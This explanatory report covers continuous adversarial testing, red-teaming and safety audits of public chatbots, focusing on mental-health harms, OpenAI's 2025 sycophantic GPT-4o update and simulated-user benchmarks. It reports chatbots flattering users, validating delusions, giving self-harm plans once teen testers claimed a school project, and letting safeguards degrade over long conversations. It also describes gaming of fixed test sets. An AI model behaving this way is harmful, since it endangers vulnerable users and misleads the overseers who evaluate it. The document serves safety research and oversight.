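# Continuous adversarial testing and recurring safety audits of public chatbots, with results reported to an oversight body

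## What is tested, what is audited, and who receives the results

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and others include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and apps designed mainly for companionship, such as Replika and Character.AI. The companies that offer chatbots to the public, called operators or vendors, test them before release and keep changing them afterward, often without an announcement. Regulators in several countries now require, or are considering, checks that continue after release. These include repeated adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a chatbot behave harmfully or break its rules and record how often they succeed, and safety audits on a fixed schedule. The results may go to an oversight body, a public authority that can demand more evidence, publish what it learns, order changes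 or impose penalties.

### The harms that brought regulators in

US state Attorneys General (2025) wrote on 9 December to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the maker of Character.AI. The concerns they listed were suicides, a murder-suicide, hospital admissions for psychosis, and chatbots with adult personas that simulated sexual activity with children and told the children to hide it from their parents. The list draws heavily on press reports, and most of the child-safety examples come from one advocacy group's report on Character.AI.

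Adam Raine's case has become the reference point for self-harm. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and cut him off from his family, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how severe the conversations were and did not end them, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The number of referrals does not settle much, because Raine sent over 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts,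 according to Morrin's *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026). A test that counted only referrals could have given the product good marks.

Other suits make similar allegations. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit in which the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Neither ruling decided whether the claims were true. By December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

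Dependence is harder to see in a transcript. Morrin, a psychosis researcher at King's College London, describes compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, all of which can occur without any overtly unsafe messages. Surveys link heavier use to worse mental health but cannot show which causes the other.

### The product and the model inside it

What a user meets is more than a language model, the trained system that generates the text. A chatbot product has several other parts, and the operator can change any of them without telling anyone:

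- the model version, which the operator can replace outright or vary from message to message (OpenAI routes some sensitive conversations to a different, "reasoning" model);
- the instructions, or system prompt, a hidden text that precedes each conversation and sets tone and rules;
- the filters that screen what users write and what the model answers;
- the memory that carries details from earlier conversations into later ones;
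- the age settings, which can alter all the rest.

Under the California bill analysed in *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), a child's chatbot would by default have deleted each conversation within 48 hours, so a tester with an adult account would have examined a different product from the one children would have used.

Many testers bypass most of these parts. They send prompts through an API, a channel that lets software reach the model directly, because that is cheap and easy to automate. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the web page. The chatbots scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Some gaps were far larger, notably on sycophancy,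 a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. One test presents a personal dispute twice, with right and wrong reversed, and counts how often the chatbot sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better on it through the API than on the web page. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API requests did almost nothing to narrow the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both channels served exactly the same model, and they switched memory off, so they may have missed some of the difference real users would see.

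Tests through the API can overstate or understate harmful behaviour in the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. With its successor, ChatGPT-5, the app did somewhat worse than the API. The sample is small, at 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, but it suggests that testers can't apply a standard correction to API results and have to test the app itself.

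### Four ways to check one conversation

Suppose a 15-year-old has talked to a chatbot every night for three weeks and told it about a lost friendship. One night she hints that she sees no point in going on, but she never asks for anything forbidden.

The simplest adversarial test would send the chatbot several hundred risky requests, some plain and some disguised, and count the harmful answers. The operator could then compare the failure rate with last month's. The test would probably miss this girl, because her trouble lies in the conversation as a whole rather than in any one request.

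Red-teaming is adversarial testing by people or programs assigned to act as difficult, vulnerable or hostile users. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the definition "fuzzier" in AI than elsewhere. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", as quoted in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). A red team could play the girl and find routes that no script foresaw. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot typically warned them, then gave detailed plans once they said the request was for a school project. Such a result proves that a weakness exists, but a regulator cannot use it to estimate how many teenagers encounter that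 weakness.

In a compliance audit, an outside auditor checks whether a company has the required policies and controls and follows them. In the girl's case, the auditor would ask for the crisis protocol, the training records and the log of flagged conversations, and might discover that nobody reviews flags at night. The auditor could complete the audit without reading any of the chatbot's messages to her.

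Those words are the subject of a behavioural audit, in which outsiders test what the product itself does. Its value depends on how long the test conversations are. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help at similar rates in the app, but ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. That difference could matter a great deal for a girl in her third week, and an average would hide it. Even 20 turns is short, since Morrin notes that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. A behavioural audit also cannot show what the company knew or whether an alert reached a person.

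A regulator would want both kinds of audit because they provide different information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly distinguish verification, which confirms a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures how a system or organisation performs. They want auditors to do both, with access to confidential records.

### By the calendar, at each change, or continuously

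Scheduled audits, usually annual, suit things that change slowly, such as staffing, lines of responsibility and incident procedures, but they are poorly suited to chatbot behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with an August run of the same scenarios through the same API address. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The August figures came from a separate run of an earlier benchmark, so differences in procedure may account for part of the change. Even so, an annual audit could have recorded either result, depending on its date.

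Checks at each change follow the product more closely. A new release or a serious incident triggers a review. The review has to look for the right things, since OpenAI's release tests missed the fault in its April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Deciding which updates count is difficult. Rules often apply to a "substantial modification", an update that materially changes what a chatbot does or how well it does it. Brundage and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on what qualifies as one for AI. If the operator decides, a series of small edits to the chatbot's instructions may never trigger a review.

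Continuous checks use automated probes that query the live product and raise an alarm when its answers drift. They catch silent updates but test in less depth. The phrase "continuous testing" is broader and covers any testing after release, whether on a short schedule or at every change. Brundage and colleagues would combine all three timings and would let an audit's conclusions expire automatically when the conditions they depend on no longer hold.

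A longitudinal audit repeats comparable methods on the same product to detect change over time. But the more often testers reuse a fixed set of questions, the easier it becomes for a company to train its model on them, and the less a good score means. Auditors can keep some of the questions secret and replace them periodically, though each replacement weakens the comparison with earlier audits.

### Who chooses, who pays, who can suppress

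*FLARE-AI* (2026) places evaluators on a spectrum of independence, from in-house staff through contractors to outsiders. "Independent" has at least three separate meanings, and a tester can be independent in one sense but not in another.

An operator that chooses its own tester can look for a lenient one. The operator also controls the tester's access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who receives access to their models and in what form.

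Payment can bias an auditor even when the contract forbids any link between the fee and the result, because the auditor will still want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "rubber stamping" they see in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list other sources of money, including insurers, industry levies and pools that a regulator administers, but recommend none because evidence on how well these work is limited. Some of them work at organisations that carry out AI assessments, so they have a stake in the growth of auditing, though not in any one way of paying for it.

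Developers who suppress findings usually do so through their contract with the tester. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments of AI systems mostly run under confidential, individually negotiated terms, and developers can influence what is published and when. The Attorneys General asked companies to let academics and civil society groups publish findings without prior approval. A researcher who uses the public app doesn't need that approval, but may breach the terms of service by automating it, and risks a closed account or a legal threat. This risk has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a legal protection for testing in good faith.

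In practice, testers with more freedom tend to have less access. A university team can choose its own target, fund its work with grants and publish what it likes, but it can test the product only from the outside. A contracted auditor may see the logs. But *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the system under audit usually generates the evidence, and that the system or its provider could alter it. An auditor with no conflict of interest can therefore still reach a wrong conclusion from bad records.

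### From test to correction

Testing makes users safer only when someone changes the product as a result. The test must produce a finding, the finding must be reported, and someone must decide on a correction and make it. The process can fail at any of these steps.

The test may examine the wrong thing, as an API test does, or the operator may recognise the testers' accounts and treat them differently. A finding also requires someone to judge that a reply was harmful, and people disagree about that, so an operator can contest a finding it dislikes. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, two human graders scored the same conversations, and their turn-by-turn scores correlated at only 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

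Reports fail when they arrive late, leave out the method, or reach only people who would rather not act. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. Someone with authority then has to decide how to respond. The Attorneys General told companies to name the executives responsible for safety and to keep revenue out of the decision. If the Raine family's allegation is correct, this step failed in that case, because the systems detected the danger and no action followed.

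Corrections can also cause harm. The family faults OpenAI for not ending the conversations, but Morrin warns against assuming that an abrupt stop is harmless, because research on psychotherapy and crisis lines links sudden endings to worse outcomes. Although no one has shown that this holds for chatbots, the possibility is reason enough to test corrections as well as the failures they address.

Woebot, a mental health chatbot, had an unusually complete process for finding, reviewing and reporting safety problems. Its founder, Alison Darcy, describes it in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. Staff collected possible safety events from user complaints, follow-up surveys and transcripts flagged by software, then judged how serious each event was and whether Woebot had caused it. A committee led by a paid outside physician regularly reviewed these events, and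 serious ones had to reach the right people within 24 hours. Darcy reports that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. She also says such governance may be "prohibitively expensive and painfully slow", and fears that the burden tempts companies to act as if no rules applied to them.

### The auditor and the oversight body

An independent auditor gathers evidence, and an oversight body can compel a company to respond to it, but a scheme may have only one of the two. The researchers who posed as 13-year-olds were independent of OpenAI, but no authority had to receive their results and OpenAI had no duty to answer them. Under California's first companion chatbot law, passed in 2025, operators must report each year from July 2027 to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data, but the operators, not an independent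 auditor, supply the figures. The law covers chatbots able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition that can include general assistants.

Auditors also need oversight. In US finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board provides it. Congress created the board after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with power to set standards, inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This board could not make a company change its chatbot, so a regulator would still have to read the reports and act on them.

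## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: a fault that release tests missed

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. It made the chatbot so sycophantic that OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days later. The company published two accounts, which together describe the tests it ran before the release, their results and why it went ahead.

### From release to withdrawal

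OpenAI's second and fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives the dates. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

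Users had complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they shared, and VentureBeat (2025) wrote that it had even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI said the chatbot also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, published on 29 April, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

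### How the training signals changed

OpenAI shapes a chatbot's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to sample prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One signal may be meant to measure accuracy, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. Their relative weights determine what the model learns.

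In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could favour sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and the account includes no weights or measurements that would let others confirm it.

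### Favourable numbers and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts to evaluate an unreleased model. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become a required release test.

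OpenAI also compared the old and new versions live in an A/B test. The small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The company judges such tests by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to elicit. A larger test with the same measures would probably have made the update look even better.

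The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these subjective doubts against good test results and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

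### A test that could have caught it

The missing test would have compared the old and new versions on conversations in which a good answer disagrees with the user. A tester might write as someone about to quit a job in anger, or as someone convinced that strangers are sending coded messages, and count how often each version goes along with the plan or belief. The test would have to run on the combined update, since each change had looked harmless separately. Memory would have to be on, because OpenAI found that it sometimes made the sycophancy worse. The test would also need a limit, set in advance, beyond which the release would stop.

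Before-and-after comparisons of chatbots are easy to misread. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra quotation marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the added text, 70% of the June programs passed, against 52% in March, so the code itself had improved.

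The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The study's original version asked only about prime numbers. When they tried composites, they found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite", so neither was doing the arithmetic. The revised study includes 500 composites and still reports the fall. However, it drew them from all composites, many of which have an obvious factor such as 2. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors. The distinction between behaviour and ability matters less for safety than for mathematics, because a sycophantic chatbot can do harm whether or not it could answer better.

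A tester also has to know how much one version's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on opinion questions. Repeating a question changed the answer 2.8% of the time in the March version and 7.0% in the June version, while 27% of answers changed between the two versions. Few others have measured this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews Chen and colleagues' study and several later ones and finds that none reports the smallest change its method could detect.

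### What OpenAI promised to change

In May 2025 OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before general release.

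OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. A legal duty that applied only to a "substantial modification" might not have covered the update for the same reason. OpenAI promised to announce subtle changes too, with their known limitations. These commitments were all voluntary, and OpenAI still judged for itself whether it had kept them.

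### Long conversations and rare emergencies

A sycophancy test made of short exchanges would still have missed safeguard failures that emerge in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that over long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. By October, OpenAI had built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on them.

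That estimate appeared in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), along with the company's first figures for how many users show signs of crisis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million earlier that month, as Kirgis and colleagues note, so the shares convert as follows:

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
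|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people fall into more than one group, so adding the rows would count them twice. The figures describe signs in messages, not diagnoses, and do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Small detection errors could also distort them. OpenAI warns that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania.

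These failures are rare, which makes them hard to find by sampling. Among 10,000 weekly users chosen at random, about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania and 15 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A small A/B test therefore includes few of the people a bad update could hurt most, so OpenAI also tests its models on conversations it selects for difficulty.

OpenAI's automated grader judged 92% of the October model's answers on psychosis, mania and similar problems acceptable, up from 27% for the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians found a smaller gain against a different baseline, with 39% fewer undesirable answers in that category than GPT-4o gave. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

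### What OpenAI tests in 2026

Since October 2025 OpenAI has included emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies in its standard tests for new models, beside its older tests for suicide and self-harm. It publishes scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. The 2026 cards use simulated users who adapt to the chatbot's answers over a long conversation, and they count the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with company policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, compares successive versions:

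| Version in ChatGPT | Self-harm | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 91.1% | 96.5% | 97.7% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of messages that broke the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant decline in safety. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses and promising to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy. The test was deliberately hard, and Sol still did better on it than the May version had. Even so, the decision resembles the one in April 2025, because OpenAI again gave favourable evidence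 from live use more weight than a warning from another source. This time OpenAI at least checked for bad answers in its live experiments, and it disclosed the warning on the day of release. But the card does not give the number of participants, and because such conversations are so rare, a small experiment could easily have missed a threefold increase.

Newer models have sometimes scored lower on safety tests than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that, for versions that reason before they answer, the self-harm score fell from 97.7% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the same three models, the mental health score fell from 98.5% to 82.0%, then rose to 99.1%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, gave safer answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, both to hard requests drawn from real use and to human red-teamers.

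Neither GPT-5.6 card lists sycophancy in its table of contents. OpenAI may well run the tests it promised in 2025, and its emotional reliance and mental health scores probably capture some of the same behaviour. But readers cannot tell from the cards whether an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, which was the question in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another method, which comes closer to ordinary use. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it to use their data, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Graders count the bad answers to forecast how often they will occur after release, and OpenAI can check the forecast once the model is out. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by about ten. The method would suit a fault like April's,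 which appeared in everyday conversations, if the graders looked for sycophancy. It replaces only one answer per conversation, so it cannot show a new model leading someone astray over many turns. It also cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

In the July card, OpenAI forecast that unacceptable mental health answers would fall from 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies to 0.02%. But it could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with real use, because it had changed the procedure in the meantime.

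### What an outsider can check

Nobody outside OpenAI can verify its estimates of users in crisis or its live experiments, because both depend on private conversations. The system card scores are almost as hard to check, because OpenAI takes the hard cases from its own users' conversations and grades the answers against its own policies. OpenAI also warns that its policies, graders and test sets change and that only scores within one table are properly comparable, so readers cannot safely combine scores from several cards to track changes over time.

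Outsiders can copy the replay method with public data. When OpenAI tried it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. The forecasts from WildChat are too rough to confirm a published rate, but they identified the better of two models more often than chance.

They can also test the models directly, which lets them compare vendors. *DelusionEval* (2026) scores models on behaviours linked to delusions, and a higher score means more of the behaviour. On "grand significance", one of its measures of sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 45.1 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 scored 6.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 22.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3, though the Gemini model ran at a minimal reasoning setting, which may have affected its result. Kirgis and colleagues tested models in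 the ChatGPT app and found about a third as much harmful behaviour in ChatGPT-5 as in GPT-4o, but they still counted nearly one sycophantic remark per ChatGPT-5 reply.

Such tests can confirm that a vendor's product has improved, but the public knows about the testers' doubts in April 2025 only because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

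## Tests with simulated users: long conversations about mental health

Outsiders can test a chatbot without waiting for its vendor to disclose doubts about it. They have one language model, the simulated user, play a troubled person and talk to the chatbot over many turns, and another, the judge model, grade the conversation. OpenAI uses the same method in its 2026 system cards, and since late 2025 clinicians and computer scientists have published a series of such tests for mental health. The method appeals partly for ethical reasons. *TherapyGym* (2026) notes that tests on real patients would require consent and careful risk management, and would repeatedly expose people to chatbots that may serve them badly. Testers can also rerun the same simulated conversations every time the vendor changes the product.

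### From profile to score

Clinicians first write a profile of each simulated user, covering the person's age, history and symptoms, how much danger they are in, and how openly they talk about it. For the 15-year-old described earlier, they might write that she has thought about suicide, only hints at it, and does not want her parents to know. VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, began with ten profiles, as Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) explain in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*. The team, most of whom work at the mental health care company Spring Health, left young people out of the first version to keep it simple.

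*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test with 30 simulated-user profiles. Each profile pairs one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief, permission to do something risky, or closeness to the chatbot.

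Next, a language model receives a profile as its instructions and writes the user's messages one at a time, responding to whatever the chatbot says. Both models' wording varies from run to run, so testers repeat each pairing, three times in SIM-VAIL and five in the first version of VERA-MH. Most testers connect to the chatbot through an API. *SIM-UT* (2026) instead tested medical chatbots through their public WhatsApp numbers, so it tested what patients actually use. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly treated a symptom as an emergency, then withdrew the advice when the simulated user played the symptom down without adding new information.

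*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further in controlling the conversation. When the chatbot suggests telling a parent, for example, the program copies the conversation and continues it twice, once with a teenager who agrees and once with one who refuses. Because the two versions are identical up to that point, comparing them isolates the effect of the teenager's answer. Most tests stop after one conversation, but *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) gave each simulated patient up to four weekly sessions.

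A judge model then reads the transcript and grades it against a written standard, or rubric. Under VERA-MH's rubric, the judge checks whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of what an AI should do. The judge rates each point as best practice, a minor fault or a high potential for harm, or marks it as not relevant, and the worst behaviour in the conversation decides the grade. SIM-VAIL's judge scores every turn from 1 to 10, using 13 mental health scales, so testers can see when a conversation began to go wrong.

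Clinicians grade some of the same conversations to check the judge. Testers first compare the clinicians' ratings with one another, because the judge cannot match experts who disagree. In VERA-MH's first round, the judge matched clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the question, and tended to be more lenient. The team revised the rubric and the judge's instructions and gave clinicians more training. Bentley, Belli and colleagues then had three clinicians rate each of 90 new conversations (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between the judge and their consensus was 0.81.

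For each new version of the chatbot, the tester runs the whole set again with the same profiles, rubric, user model and judge. If any of these changes along with the chatbot, the tester can't tell which change affected the score.

| Test | Simulated users | Systems tested | Conversations | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH (Bentley and colleagues) | 10 profiles | 3 | 90 | 20 turns |
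| SIM-VAIL (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | 30 profiles | 9 | 810 | 10 turns |
| Steenstra and colleagues | 15 profiles | 6, including 2 controls | 369 | 48 turns each for patient and therapist |
| SAFE-Teen (Mock and colleagues) | 983 variants of 106 scenarios | 18 | 32,555 | 20 exchanges |

### What the simulated patients ran into

Steenstra and colleagues simulated 15 patients with alcohol use disorder. The patients covered five types of drinker, taken from a large US survey, at three stages of readiness to change. After each message from the "therapist", the patient model updated ten ratings of its character's state of mind, such as hopelessness and craving. Between sessions, a language model wrote an account of the patient's week and decided whether anything bad had happened, from a quarrel to a suicide.

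Each therapist had 30 simulated courses of treatment. One version of ChatGPT's model had almost no instructions. Another had detailed instructions for motivational interviewing, a counselling method often used for addiction, along with a crisis protocol, and a Gemini model had the same instructions. The fourth was Character.AI's popular "Psychologist". The two controls were a deliberately cruel chatbot and a US government booklet about drinking, which the patients "read" in pieces. The researchers had planned 720 sessions but completed 369, because patients who dropped out or died had no further sessions. Every patient of the cruel chatbot left after one session, so the method can at least recognise gross malpractice. The other five had these results:

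| Source of help | Adverse events | Of which suicides | Severe psychological crises in sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal instructions | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini, counselling instructions | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, counselling instructions | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The counselling instructions made ChatGPT more likely to ask about danger, but its simulated patients had many more adverse events. There were too few suicides to show a statistically significant difference between the systems. The booklet's result is hard to treat as a forecast for real readers. A language model invented these events, so the counts are more useful for comparing chatbots under the same conditions than for predicting harm.

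The transcripts may be more useful than the totals, because they show how a conversation fails. One simulated patient described depression as a flooded mine, and Character.AI's chatbot kept discussing ways through the tunnel instead of turning its attention to the patient. By the end, the patient said there was no "me" left. Steenstra and colleagues call this co-rumination, meaning that the chatbot repeatedly goes over the user's distress without helping.

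SIM-VAIL suggests why such failures depend on the user. Reassuring someone is usually kind, but it can reinforce the compulsions of a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and agreement can strengthen a paranoid belief. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbot behaviour was most concerning with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and least concerning with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score and Grok 4 the worst. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, which could have affected the ranking, and vendors have since replaced the models in the study.

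SAFE-Teen, published in November 2026, is the most recent of these tests and measures how much a chatbot's hidden instructions can change the result. Mock and colleagues ran each scenario with and without instructions that gave the user's age range and put a teenager's safety first. They counted a failure whenever a chatbot broke a criterion in any variant of a scenario. With the instructions, the failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Without the instructions, pushing back on a chatbot's refusal raised failures on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points.

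Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and Mock and colleagues used a model to analyse this reasoning. When the reasoning missed a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but did not plan every step the rubric required, 58% failed, and when it planned all the steps, 14% failed. Vendors may therefore gain more by improving how chatbots respond to risks than by improving detection alone, although the cases with good plans may have been easier.

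### Early failures or slow decline

Two 2026 studies of persistent hostile users reached different conclusions about when safeguards fail. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) found that the share of safe replies kept falling over long conversations. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. They ran thousands of conversations, but tested only three openly available models and two harmful requests, and used a single automatic classifier to label every reply.

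*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found that failures came early. Of 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, four ended in failure, three in the first round and one in the second. In the others, the models tended to refuse more firmly as the conversation went on. With so few conversations, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%.

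The studies also measured different things. Owiredu-Ashley stopped at the first failure and so could not see what would have followed, while Salmani and Lewis kept counting unsafe replies after the first. Neither study dealt with users in a mental health crisis, but SIM-VAIL did. On average, concern rose over the turns, but some conversations went wrong just after the first turn and stayed bad, some worsened gradually, some recovered and some remained safe throughout.

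Chatbots do not always get worse over a long conversation. Morrin describes a 40-turn test in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good answers about suicide and self-harm as the conversation lengthened, while the October version stayed fairly steady. A test that grades only the last message would miss an early failure followed by a recovery, and a short test would miss a failure that comes late. Grading every turn of a long conversation would catch both, though it costs more.

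### How many conversations a test needs

A chatbot that gets through 30,000 test conversations without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 30,000 conversations without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 10,000. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If each had one such conversation, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 120 failures a week.

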